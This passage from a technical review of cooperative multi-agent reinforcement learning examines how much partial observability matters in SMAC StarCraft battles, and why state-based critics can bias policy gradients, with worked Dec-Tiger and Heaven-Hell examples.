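Ellis and colleagues noticed a similar effect in a later experiment and suggest that the mask encourages agents to put heavy weight on attacks, since they will attack only when it is legal. So open-loop success does not strictly prove that a fixed sequence of actions wins the battle. But the mask can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of policy failed on every map of SMACv2, which randomises the starting positions. And even with the mask, these agents won without knowing anyone's health, where their teammates were, or anything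 about enemies more than 6 units away.

The failures are harder to interpret. On 2c_vs_64zg, one algorithm found a good open-loop policy where another found none, so good ones might exist on the other four maps as well. It is also quite plausible that some of these maps require observations. Samvelyan and colleagues describe 5m_vs_6m as a battle that requires precise control to win consistently, and a single wasted shot can throw off a memorised sequence. But if agents do need observations there, this only shows that what they can see is useful, not that they would gain from seeing more or from a teammate telling them more.

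### Predicting the score with everything hidden

In a further experiment, Ellis and colleagues trained three teams per map as usual with QMIX, whose mixing network estimates the team's expected future reward. They recorded 8,192 battles from each team for training and 4,096 for evaluation. They then set all the features in the observations and global state to zero and trained a new network of the same design to predict the original team's value estimates. This left the new network with little information except how far the battle had progressed.

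Its root-mean-squared error was between 5 and 10% of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%. Ellis and colleagues take this as evidence that the values do not really depend on the observations, and that SMAC lacks both randomness and meaningful partial observability. The table gives the errors over whole battles, next to the open-loop results.

| Battle | Error, everything hidden | Error, nothing hidden | Good open-loop policy found? |
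|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3.7% | 2.5% | not shown |
| 27m_vs_30m | 5.1% | 3.6% | yes |
| 8m_vs_9m | 6.1% | 3.6% | yes |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.2% | 1.8% | yes, with QMIX |
| corridor | 7.8% | 3.7% | no |
| MMM2 | 8% | 3.8% | yes, with QMIX |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.7% | 4.1% | no |
| 6h_vs_8z | 12% | 5.2% | no |
| 5m_vs_6m | 21% | 14% | no |

The two experiments order the maps fairly similarly. All four open-loop failures are near the bottom of the table, with only one success, MMM2, ranked among them. So the error seems to be a reasonable guide to which maps depend more on observations.

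Its absolute size is much harder to interpret, because the network predicts how much reward is left, which doesn't directly show which action is best. For example, an agent might see which of two doors hides a treasure worth 10 points and always open that door. The value is 10 every time, so a network with no information about the doors can predict it with zero error, but an agent without that information would open the right door only half the time. Similarly, if a SMAC team wins most of its battles in much the same way, the reward left at each timestep will be predictable even if every decision the team made depended on what it saw.

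The errors are also large compared with the differences between actions. In 5m_vs_6m, the average value is about 8.1, and the network with everything hidden is off by about 1.7. One Marine's shot is worth 0.23 points of reward there, so the error equals seven or eight shots. In 27m_vs_30m, the error is only 5.1% of the average, but a shot is worth only 0.065 points, so the error again equals seven or eight shots. Marine 1's choice between two targets was worth 0.27 points in immediate reward.

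The error in predicting the team's total value does not show that the hidden features matter either. An error that raises or lowers the estimated value of every action by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged, so the agent would still choose correctly. To find out whether the features matter, one would have to measure how often the best action changes when they are removed.

The same experiment also hid one kind of information at a time. Hiding the positions of all teammates increased the error by no more than 0.4% of the average value on any of the nine maps. Hiding information about enemies usually increased it more. In 2c_vs_64zg, enemy health alone accounted for about two thirds of the increase in error between hiding nothing and hiding everything. The teammate result fits the idea that agents gain little from knowing more about where their teammates are, although the objection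 about the two doors applies here too.

### Memory, and what teammates know

If hidden information rarely changed the best action, agents should rarely benefit from memory. The evidence on memory is less favourable to the claim. Samvelyan and colleagues found memory unnecessary in 3s5z but crucial in 3s_vs_5z. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from memory on nine of the original SMAC maps, rebuilt in SMAX, a simulator of SMAC-style battles that runs without StarCraft II.

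They trained agents with and without memory, ten runs of each, using both IPPO and MAPPO. They counted memory as useful only if it reliably raised the team's reward and if the agents' actions depended on their histories in a way that the current observation did not explain. Memory met both criteria on all nine of the original SMAC maps. Across all 37 scenarios in the study, which came from several benchmarks, it met them on only 16, including those nine.

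This is good evidence that the latest observation is not enough on these maps. The test measures only whether the gain is reliable, not how large it is, and it doesn't show what the agents remember. If they remember when their own weapons last fired, for example, they don't need teammates to tell them. The result is therefore evidence about whether hidden information matters, but it leaves open whether teammates need to share it.

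Tessera and colleagues examined teammates' information with a measure that they call private information flow, and they relate it to the idea of Ellis and colleagues. For agents $i$ and $j$ it is

$$I(h_i \,;\, a_j \mid h_j),$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the agents' histories, including their current observations, and $a_j$ is the action that $j$ takes. The quantity $I$, the conditional mutual information, measures how much better one can predict $j$'s action from both histories than from $j$'s history alone. Tessera and colleagues compared their estimates with a baseline in which they had shuffled the agents' actions. Private information flow exceeded the baseline on six of the nine SMAC maps.

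This seems to contradict Ellis and colleagues, but the measure has a problem. Without communication, agent $j$ chooses its action from its own history $h_j$, perhaps with a random draw of its own. Once all of $h_j$ is known, $h_i$ therefore doesn't help predict that action, and the exact value is zero for any such team, even in Dec-Tiger, where agents badly need each other's information.

The estimates come out positive because the estimation is imperfect. Tessera and colleagues estimate the quantity from a limited number of battles, using a compressed version of each history. If the estimator misses part of what $j$ knew, $i$'s view of the same battle can help fill the gap, and this would happen most easily when the agents see much the same things. Shuffling the actions does not correct for this, because it also breaks the link between $j$'s actions and $j$'s own history. Tessera and colleagues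 caution that their results describe what the trained policies do, not what the maps strictly require. The results on the six maps are therefore weak evidence that agents need each other's information.

### Letting agents see more, or less

A more direct test is to widen the agents' sight range, which should raise the win rate if hidden information decides many battles. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trained QMIX on six maps with sight ranges of 9, 15 and 21. An agent at the centre of a map of 32 by 32 units with a sight range of 21 can see everything but the extreme corners. The table shows the average percentage of battles won over five training runs.

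| Battle | Sight 9 | Sight 15 | Sight 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 45 | 23 | 12 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 40 | 12 | 19 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 72 | 50 | 29 |
| 3s5z | 85 | 81 | 78 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 57 | 19 |

A wider sight range never improved performance, and on most maps it reduced performance a great deal. An agent with a wider view could in principle ignore the extra inputs and play as before, so the drop must come from learning. More inputs make it harder to learn which ones matter, which the paper calls the sight range dilemma.

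The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation as high as 41 points for 3s_vs_5z at a sight range of 15. A wider view also made the mixing network's input more repetitive, because this version of SMAC builds its global state from the agents' observations. The extra information may therefore have been useful even though QMIX couldn't turn it into wins. Still, if winning on one of these maps had depended heavily on seeing enemies 10 or 15 units away, the wider view would probably have improved the results at least a little.

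A narrower view can hurt on a map designed to make sight matter. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (2023) reports an experiment on 1o_10b_vs_1r, a map used in research on learned communication. An Overseer, a flying scout, has found an enemy Roach, and ten Banelings, which attack by blowing themselves up, have to reach it. QMIX won 39% of its training battles with a sight range of 5 and 63% with a range of 10. It also did better with the longer range in three sets of test battles, including ones unlike those it had trained on. The paper suggests that agents in SMAC generally decide better when they know more of the global state. The results on the six standard maps don't support that for ranges beyond 9, and 1o_10b_vs_1r is not a typical SMAC battle.

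The map 1o2r_vs_4r comes from *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019), which introduced NDQ, a method in which agents learn to send each other short messages. To test it, Wang and colleagues made SMAC harder for agents that cannot communicate. They cut the sight range from 9 to 2 and used six maps, several with difficult terrain or random starting positions. Their description of 1o2r_vs_4r closely fits the idea of meaningful partial observability. An Overseer and four enemy Reapers start together at a random point, and two friendly Roaches start at another. The Overseer sees the Reapers, and the Roaches must kill them without knowing where they are. Because the location is random, the Roaches cannot work it out from the timestep or from memory, so they need a message from the Overseer.

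In 3b_vs_1h1m, three Banelings have to hit a Hydralisk at the same moment, because a Medivac will heal it if they arrive separately. In MMM, a battle between two identical mixed armies, the Medivac needs to know how badly hurt its own soldiers are. With a sight range of 9, it could see this without being told.

NDQ beat ordinary QMIX, and Wang and colleagues say its advantage was clearest on the maps with the most randomness, 1o2r_vs_4r, 3b_vs_1h1m and 1o10b_vs_1r. When they removed 80% of the messages from the trained teams at test time, the agents did about as well as before, and one or two bits were often enough to coordinate. When they removed all the messages, the win rate fell dramatically. These agents were using information that only their teammates had, which is what meaningful partial observability requires.

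Wang and colleagues changed several things at once, including lowering the enemy script's difficulty from the usual "very difficult" to medium, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the shorter sight. Their account suggests that randomness mattered a lot, since the advantage of messages was clearest on the maps where agents could not know in advance where things would be. This agrees with the open-loop results, where a fixed start let agents do without most of their observations.

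Later work on communication kept these maps and largely avoided the standard ones. *CGIBNet* (2021), which studies teams that can send only a limited amount of data, finds the common SMAC maps unsuitable for evaluating communication because agents see far enough and stand close enough together that each can get all the information about the others from its own observation. That is a little too strong, since an agent can't see whether a teammate's weapon is ready. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses four scenarios, called SMAC-Comm, that were specially built to make agents depend on each other's observations. They include 1o_10b_vs_1r and 5z_vs_1ul, in which five Zealots must kill one powerful Ultralisk.

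## Why can a critic that sees the true state mislead agents that do not?

*A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) showed that a critic with only the state can bias the updates and so push policies in the wrong direction. The state is an appealing input for the critic because the simulator provides it in full during training, and it is short and accurate, while a history is long and repetitive. COMA's critic relied on the state, and many later methods copied it, mostly for engineering convenience.

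*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) had already shown that the problem can arise with a single agent. One of its test tasks, Heaven-Hell, illustrates this. An agent stands in a corridor that forks towards two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1, and it doesn't know which is which. A priest at a third dead end will tell it, so the agent should walk to the priest, return to the fork and take the good exit.

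The state in this task includes only the agent's position and the location of the good exit, not whether the agent has visited the priest. An agent that has learned which exit is good and an agent that must guess can therefore be at the fork in the same state, so a state-based critic gives both the same value.

This matters because the critic's job is to give credit to useful actions. Each update uses $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Suppose the trip from the fork to the priest and back takes $n$ steps and earns no reward on the way. If we add up the updates over the trip, discounting as usual, the values in the middle cancel and leave

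$$\gamma^n V(s) - V(s),$$

where $s$ is the state at the fork, which is the same at both ends. With $\gamma = 1$ the trip earns no credit at all. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a trip of ten steps it earns about $-0.1\,V(s)$, which is a small penalty whenever the fork has a positive value. But the trip is what makes winning possible. A critic that receives the history can raise its estimate as soon as the agent hears the answer.

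### Three values for the same moment

Take a team with fixed policies, and write $\mathbf{h}$ for its joint history and $\mathbf{a}$ for its joint action. We can define three different action values:

- $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ is the discounted reward the team can expect if its joint history is $\mathbf{h}$, it takes $\mathbf{a}$ now, and it then follows its policies.
- $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the corresponding value if we know only that the state is $s$. It blends together all the histories that could have led the team to $s$.
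- $Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$ is the value if we know both. The history determines how the agents will behave, and the state determines how the world will respond.

Each one gives a formula for updating the weights $\psi_i$ of agent $i$'s policy:

$$g_h = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big],$$
$$g_s = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, \mathbf{a})\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big],$$
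$$g_{h,s} = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big].$$

The averages are over the situations the team meets in play, with later steps weighted less because of the discount. Up to a constant factor, $g_h$ is the true gradient of the team's expected reward, so the test for the other two is whether they agree with it.

The state-based gradient $g_s$ does agree if, for every joint history and action,

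$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \mathbf{h})\, Q(s, \mathbf{a}).$$

Here $P(s \mid \mathbf{h})$, also called the belief, is the probability of state $s$ given the whole joint history $\mathbf{h}$. The value of the history must equal the average of the state values, weighted by these probabilities.

Averaging over the possible states always gives the correct value if we keep the history fixed, as in $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \mathbf{h})\, Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$. The result can be wrong if we use $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ instead, because it averages over every history that could have led to state $s$, including some with growls that the agents never heard.

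$Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ is awkward to define. It requires the probability that the team takes each action in a given state, but that probability depends on the agents' histories, and so on how far into the episode they are. Baisero and Amato proved that for agents with memory there is in general no time-independent $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$. The critic's target may therefore keep shifting during training. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the probability of an action in a state as the share of the team's discounted visits to that state on which it takes that action. This always gives a definite number, though the tiger example will show that the number can be strange.

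### Two histories with the same belief

The condition can fail when two joint histories, $\mathbf{h}_A$ and $\mathbf{h}_B$, lead to the same belief (the same probability for each state) but the agents' policies behave differently after $\mathbf{h}_A$ than after $\mathbf{h}_B$. The team will then generally earn different rewards, so $Q(\mathbf{h}_A, \mathbf{a}) \neq Q(\mathbf{h}_B, \mathbf{a})$. But the average of the state values depends on the history only through the belief, so it is the same for both histories, and the critic must be wrong about at least one of them.

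Such pairs are common. In Heaven-Hell, all paths that end at the same spot without a visit to the priest lead to the same belief. In Dec-Tiger, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door before anyone has listened. If both agents then listen once and hear growls from opposite sides, the two growls cancel and the odds are even again. But the team is now worse off, because each agent has a reason to favor a different door and neither knows that its teammate disagrees.

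### Listening twice for the tiger

Lyu and colleagues work through a numerical example in Dec-Tiger. Growls are 85% reliable, as before, and the team loses 2 points each time it listens. If both agents open the treasure door, the team gets 20. It loses 50 if both open the tiger's door and 100 if they open different doors. Opening a door ends the episode. Each agent listens twice and then opens the door that seems safer, choosing at random if it heard one growl from each side. The calculation does not discount rewards ($\gamma = 1$).

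We first need the value of the final step. An agent hears two correct growls with probability $0.85^2 = 0.7225$, and one of each with probability 0.255, in which case it guesses correctly half the time. It therefore opens the treasure door with probability $0.7225 + 0.1275 = 0.85$. Given the tiger's location, the two agents' errors are independent, so the expected reward for opening is

$$0.7225 \times 20 + 0.0225 \times (-50) + 0.255 \times (-100) = -12.175.$$

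The 100-point penalty for disagreeing is what makes this negative. At the start of the episode, the team will listen twice and then open, so the true value is

$$-2 - 2 - 12.175 = -16.175.$$

(This isn't a good policy. Agreeing in advance to open the left door straight away would average $-15$. The example only needs a fixed policy.)

The state-based critic receives only the tiger's location, which never changes during an episode. It has no information about how many times the agents have listened. The team makes three decisions per episode in the same state, two of which are to listen and one of which is to open. By Lyu and colleagues' definition, the team therefore listens with probability 2/3 and opens with probability 1/3 whenever it is in that state. The value of listening has to satisfy

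$$Q = -2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,Q + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(-12.175),$$

which gives $Q = -18.175$. The result is exactly what we'd get for a team that decides at random after each growl whether to listen again, with probability 2/3. Such a team listens three times on average, at a cost of 6 points, and then opens for $-12.175$. The critic is out by 2 points because it values a team that listens three times, while the real one listens twice.

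Training the critic on the total reward that followed each listening step, rather than on its own next estimate, would give a different wrong value. The total is $-16.175$ for the first listen and $-14.175$ for the second, so the critic would settle on their average, $-15.175$.

The errors are much larger than 2 points after the agents have heard something. The table shows the value of both agents listening now, after various joint histories. The values in the second and third rows follow from the same rules and policy.

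| What the agents have heard | Chance that the tiger is on the left | True value of listening now | State-based critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 50% | −16.175 | −18.175 |
| one growl each, both from the left | 97% | −1.0 | −18.175 |
| one growl each, from opposite sides | 50% | −52.7 | −18.175 |
| two growls each, left then right for both | 50% | −14.175 | −18.175 |
| two growls each, all from the left | 99.9% | 17.93 | −18.175 |

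The first and third rows are the pair of histories with the same belief, and their true values differ by 36 points. In the last two rows the agents would normally open a door, so the value is for a team that instead listens once more and then opens one. For the last row, Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, the expected reward for opening the right-hand door. Subtracting the 2-point penalty for the extra listen gives 17.93. With either value, the state-based critic is wrong by more than 35 points.

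Giving the critic the timestep would fix only part of this. It would then output the correct value of $-16.175$ at the start, but after each agent had heard one growl, it would output $-14.175$ whatever they had heard. That is the average of the second and third rows, weighted by how often they occur. The 2022 paper found more generally that state values are biased even in episodes of fixed length, the only case it considered, where those values are well defined.

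The state-based critic can mislead the agents because it averages over everything they might have heard. It still estimates the value of the team's real policies, including the mistakes the agents make because they don't know where the tiger is. Imitation learning, where an agent copies a teacher that sees the state, has a different problem. A teacher that knew the tiger's location would never listen, so a student copying it would never learn to listen.

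### From wrong values to wrong updates

A critic with wrong values can still train a policy correctly. If it is wrong by the same amount for every action an agent could take, the error acts like a baseline and cancels out of the average update. Errors in different situations could also cancel one another. Lyu and colleagues therefore prove separately that the gradients $g_s$ and $g_h$ can differ. They use a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for each history and action. Each entry has its own component of the gradient, so errors elsewhere cannot cancel an error in that component.

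In Dec-Tiger, the error does vary between actions. Opening a door ends the episode, so its value depends only on where the tiger is and which doors the agents open, and the state-based critic gets it exactly right. The error is all in the value of listening, which can change which action looks better. In the fourth row of the table, both agents have heard one growl from each side. Listening again is worth $-14.175$ and both agents opening the left door is worth $-15$, so listening is better. The state-based critic gives $-18.175$ for listening and $-15$ for opening, which reverses the order.

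Lyu and colleagues also illustrate the biased gradient with numbers, but they chose the wrong action for it. For an agent that has heard two growls from the left and opens the right-hand door, they report an average value of 4.465 from the state-based critic and a true value of $-0.854$. Both should be $-0.854$, because opening a door ends the episode. The values for listening do show the bias clearly, and the general proof doesn't rely on this example.

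### When the state is enough

The state-based critic is unbiased if the history adds nothing to the state, so that $Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a})$. This holds, for example, when the state determines how the agents will act. According to the 2022 paper, it is enough for the policies to be reactive and for the state to determine exactly what each agent observes. Two teams in the same state then have the same observations and behave in the same way from then on, whatever happened to them earlier. The agents don't have to see everything, since the state can determine even a very limited view.

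Even when the agent's policy is reactive, a critic that sees only the state can give the wrong value, as Baisero and Amato show with a small example. The world is good or bad with equal probability and never changes. A good world always shows the signal "good", and a bad one shows "good" or "bad" with equal probability. The agent copies the latest signal as its action and earns 1 point whenever it chooses "good". If the first signal is "good", there is a 2/3 chance that the world is good. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value is then 8.5, but the expected state value is 8.33. The difference of 1/6 comes from the bad world, where the state value averages over both signals and so counts only a 1/2 chance that the agent chooses "good", although this agent has just seen "good" and is certain to choose it.

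Baisero and Amato proved that a state-based critic is unbiased under a stricter condition, where the policy is reactive and observations match states one-to-one. They point out that such a task is really fully observable. They think this explains some early successes of state-based critics in robotics, where the robot's camera had a virtually complete view of the workspace. They expect a state-based critic will probably still help when a task is almost fully observable.

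Memory may also be unnecessary in tasks where the agents see little. Lyu and colleagues give the example of two agents that must meet on a grid when each sees only its own position. The best plan is to walk to an agreed square and wait there, so remembering past observations doesn't help. A state-based critic does little harm in such a task. The risk is greatest when agents must collect information and remember it, as in Heaven-Hell and Dec-Tiger.

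### Giving the critic both

A simple remedy is to give the critic the state as well as the history. By the law of total expectation,

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \mathbf{h})\, Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}),$$

for any task and any policies. The agents choose their actions from their histories alone, so the term $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ doesn't change with the state once the history is fixed. We can therefore average over the states first, which turns $g_{h,s}$ into $g_h$. Baisero and Amato proved this for one agent, and Lyu and colleagues for teams.

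Amato writes that giving the state to the mixing network, as methods like QMIX do, does not introduce bias, because the network uses the state alongside the agents' history-based values, not in place of them. However, it may limit what the method can represent if the mixing weights depend on the state but not on the history.

The price of the extra input is variance. Lyu and colleagues proved that, with exact values, a history-state critic's updates vary at least as much as those of a critic that receives the joint history alone. Leaving out constant factors, the difference is

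$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat g_{h,s}] - \operatorname{Var}[\hat g_h] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\big)\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\hat g$ is the update from a single sampled situation. The extra variance comes from how much the value changes between the states that the agents can't tell apart. In the second row of the tiger table, both agents have heard one growl from the left. The history-based value of listening again is always $-1.0$. The history-state value is about $+1$ if the tiger really is on the left, which happens 97% of the time, and about $-64$ if it is on the right. The average is the same, but an occasional update is enormous. Baisero and Amato expect this to matter less as training goes on, since agents that learn to gather information become less uncertain about the state.

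The same argument applies to a state-based critic in the special cases where it is unbiased. In Lyu and colleagues' example, a barista serves tea without knowing whether the client prefers tea or coffee. The reward is +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one. The history-based value of serving tea is 0, while the state-based value is +1 or −1 depending on the client's preference. So if the values are exact, a state-based critic never has an advantage over a joint-history critic in both bias and variance.

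However, these results compare exact action values, which actor-critic methods have to estimate from the rewards the team received. Those rewards depend on the true state whichever critic is used, so a critic that sees the state can make updates less noisy. Suppose half of the barista's clients leave a tip of 10 whatever they are served, and the state records which ones do. A history-based critic can subtract only the average tip of 5, so every update contains an error of 5 points up or down that has nothing to do with the drink. A critic that also receives the state can subtract the exact tip. The theorem holds for exact values, but it doesn't show that adding the state makes training noisier in practice.

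### Where the bias showed up

Baisero and Amato tested the three kinds of critic on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs for each method. They first confirmed that the tasks need memory by training agents that received only their latest two or four actions and observations. Those agents did badly on most tasks. The table groups the results.

| Tasks | History-based critic | State-based critic | History-state critic |
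|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two sizes) | failed | failed | solved |
| Shopping (two sizes): find out where an item is, remember it and buy it | learned | slow, with worse final results | better or faster than both |
| Car-Flag | failed | did well | did equally well |
| Cleaner | did well | improved, then collapsed | did equally well |
| Memory-Four-Rooms (two sizes): find the exit that matches a coloured beacon | did well | failed | did equally well |

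The state-based critic did well on only one of the five kinds of task, as the theory predicts for tasks that depend on gathering information. The history-based critic failed on two kinds, although its exact values would give the correct gradient. Those values are evidently hard to learn from long histories, and the state makes them easier to learn. Heaven-Hell is the clearest case, since only the critic with both history and state learned to solve it. Baisero and Amato could see why in the critics' estimates at the fork, where the history-state critic gave a higher value to an agent that had visited the priest, while the state-based critic gave the same value with or without the visit.

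The results for teams are less dramatic. Lyu and colleagues tested many popular tasks and found no significant gap between the critics on most of them. The bias seemed to have an effect in Predator and Prey, where a team chases a moving target. The history-state critic was clearly ahead there, especially late in training, and they suggest that bias kept the state-based critic's policies from converging. This is plausible, because a bias should matter most once the easy improvements have been made. But the history-based critic also trailed, and the same kind of bias can't be the cause, so difficulty in learning the values must explain at least some of the gaps.

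In Move Box, the bias may have helped. Two agents have to push a heavy box together, for 100 points if it reaches a far target and 10 if it reaches a near one. An agent that heads for the far target gets nothing unless its teammate does too, so early in training the near target looks better to both. With history-based critics, the team learned to push the box to the near target, while with a state-based critic it reached the far one. Following the true gradient leads only to a local optimum, so an error in the gradient can occasionally push the team out of a poor one. But the theory does not guarantee that the error will point towards something better, and Lyu and colleagues found that state-based critics usually pushed policies towards worse results. In a recycling task where two robots must cooperate to collect large items and each must estimate the other's remaining battery, none of the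 critics led the team to collect them.

### Critics that are not perfect

Lyu and colleagues' theorems all assume that the critic has learned its values perfectly. Real critics are neural networks trained on limited data, and the policies they evaluate keep changing, so their estimates are always somewhat out of date. This adds approximation error to the bias in the theorems. The error is often smaller for a critic that sees the state, because a short list of facts is easier to learn from than a long history. A state-based critic can therefore outperform a history-based one in practice, even where the theory favors the latter, if its theoretical bias is smaller than the other's approximation error. Lyu and colleagues recommend the history-state critic as the default for an unfamiliar task because it has no theoretical bias and its values are usually easier to learn.

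Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps such a critic by acting as a useful summary of the history, because decisions depend on the belief and the true state is one random draw from it. The state can't be supplying information missing from the history values, since the correct gradient requires only those. If the state acts as a summary, any other state drawn from the belief would do just as well. That is true of exact values, but with sampled rewards the true state can do more, as in the example of the barista's tips.

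More recent theory has begun to drop the assumption of perfect critics. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) analyses agents whose memory is a compressed summary of their history, as a recurrent network's is. Two histories can leave the agent with the same memory even if they are evidence of different states, and a critic that receives only the memory must give them the same value. The paper bounds how far the learned policy can fall short after limited training, and the errors from this confusion disappear from the bound when the critic also receives the state. The analysis covers critics that are linear functions of fixed features, so it explains why the state can help but not how much it will help a large neural network.

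A critic may not need the whole state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) proved in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the gradient stays unbiased when the critic receives any signal that depends on the state. The averaging argument above shows why: once the history is fixed, we can average over the values of any signal just as we averaged over states. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests for choosing a signal. One measures statistical dependence before training starts, and the other checks afterwards whether the signal improved the critic's predictions. In their experiments, well-chosen signals matched or beat the full state while containing less information.

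## Why do state-based critics work on SMAC all the same?

Critics that see only the state failed on most of Baisero and Amato's navigation tasks but did well on SMAC. Lyu and colleagues had proved that such critics can be biased when used to train teams, yet they found that these critics gave the best overall results in most of the SMAC battles they tried.

State-based critics may work on SMAC because their bias there is close to zero, as an agent's past hardly changes what it does in a given state. Another possible reason is that the bias is significant but smaller than the errors a history-based critic makes, because neural networks have difficulty learning from long histories. The second reason doesn't depend on SMAC's battles, so it could apply equally well to a game where hidden information mattered a great deal.

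### When the bias is exactly zero

Suppose every agent has a reactive policy, $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, and each agent's observation is a fixed function of the state, $o_i = O_i(s)$. The probability that the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ is then

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_i\big(a_i \mid O_i(s)\big),$$

which depends on the state and nothing else. The value of a history and state together must satisfy

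$$Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) = r(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) \sum_{\mathbf{a}'} \pi(\mathbf{a}' \mid s')\, Q(\mathbf{h}', s', \mathbf{a}'),$$

where $\mathbf{h}'$ is the joint history one step later. The history appears on the right only inside $Q$ itself. If we delete it from both sides, we get the equation for the state value $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, so setting $Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ for every history solves the equation above. Lyu and colleagues prove that equations of this form have only one solution when $\gamma < 1$, so this must be it. Averaging over the states that a history allows then gives

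$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \mathbf{h})\, Q(s, \mathbf{a}),$$

which is exactly the condition for an unbiased state-based gradient.

Dec-Tiger breaks both assumptions, since the growls are random even when the tiger's location is fixed, and the agents remember them. MADDPG, an actor-critic method from 2017, popularised centralised critics alongside COMA. It satisfies both assumptions in its own test environments. Lyu and colleagues point out that its theory is correct only under these assumptions, and that later researchers gave its agents memory without revisiting the theory.

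A state-based critic would be unbiased even for reactive agents with a sight range of zero, because the state would still determine their observations. An unbiased critic is therefore weak evidence that SMAC agents see nearly everything.

### How close SMAC comes

SMAC satisfies the assumption about observations fairly well. It adds no noise to them, and on a given map the positions, health and types of the units determine what is within a distance of 9 from each agent.

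The derivation assumes the complete state, but SMAC's global state leaves out the enemies' weapon cooldowns and the time left before the battle counts as lost. An agent's history can contain hints about both, so a state-based critic could be somewhat biased even when the agents are reactive. The bias is probably small, because weapons recharge quickly and most battles end before the time limit.

The assumption that policies are reactive is false on SMAC, because agents there usually have recurrent policies, and Tessera and colleagues found memory useful on all nine of the original maps they tested. COMA's convergence proof also treats the team as if it followed a single policy based on the state. Lyu and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely to hold on SMAC, since two histories that lead to the same state can produce different action probabilities. But they also conclude that a state-based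 critic introduces no significant bias there. Both claims can be true if the differences in behaviour are small or unimportant.

We can make this more precise. Let $\rho(\mathbf{a} \mid s)$ be the share of the team's visits to state $s$ on which it takes $\mathbf{a}$, which is what the state-based critic assumes about the team's behaviour. Subtracting the equation for the state value from the one for the history-state value gives

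$$Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\mathbf{a}'} \pi(\mathbf{a}' \mid \mathbf{h}')\big(Q(\mathbf{h}', s', \mathbf{a}') - Q(s', \mathbf{a}')\big) + \sum_{\mathbf{a}'} \big(\pi(\mathbf{a}' \mid \mathbf{h}') - \rho(\mathbf{a}' \mid s')\big)\, Q(s', \mathbf{a}')\Big].$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest possible gap on the left, ignoring its sign. The first sum is then at most $\Delta$. The second is at most $D \times R$, where $D$ is the most that knowing the history can shift the team's action probabilities (as a total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1) and $R$ is the largest difference in value between two joint actions in the same state. So $\Delta \le \gamma(\Delta + DR)$, and

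$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, D R.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the first factor is 99, so the bound is much too loose to estimate the bias on any real map. But it shows that the bias can arise only if histories change what the agents do and that change affects the reward.

### Memory that does no harm

An agent's memory creates no bias if the state also contains whatever the agent remembers. Suppose a Stalker remembers when it last fired and retreats until its weapon is ready. The global state includes the weapon's cooldown, so it still determines what the Stalker will do, and the derivation works as before with the cooldown added to the observation. The same is true of an agent that tracks its own position on the map. This may be why a state-based critic is safe in 3s_vs_5z, where the Stalkers have to kite, even though memory can be crucial there. In Heaven-Hell, by contrast, the agent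 remembers whether the priest has told it the answer, and the state doesn't include that.

A state-based critic can give wrong values when agents need to remember a hidden enemy. Suppose that in 5m_vs_6m an enemy with 21 health has just moved out of everyone's sight. In half of the battles that reach this state, a Marine saw where it went, follows it and kills it. In the other half, no one saw, and the enemy survives. Under the shaped reward, the damage and the kill are worth $(21 + 10) \times 20 / 530 \approx 1.17$ points. The state-based critic gives both situations the same value, which is about 0.58 too low when a Marine saw where the enemy went and about 0.58 too high when no one did. It would also give a Marine no credit for stepping forward to keep the enemy in view.

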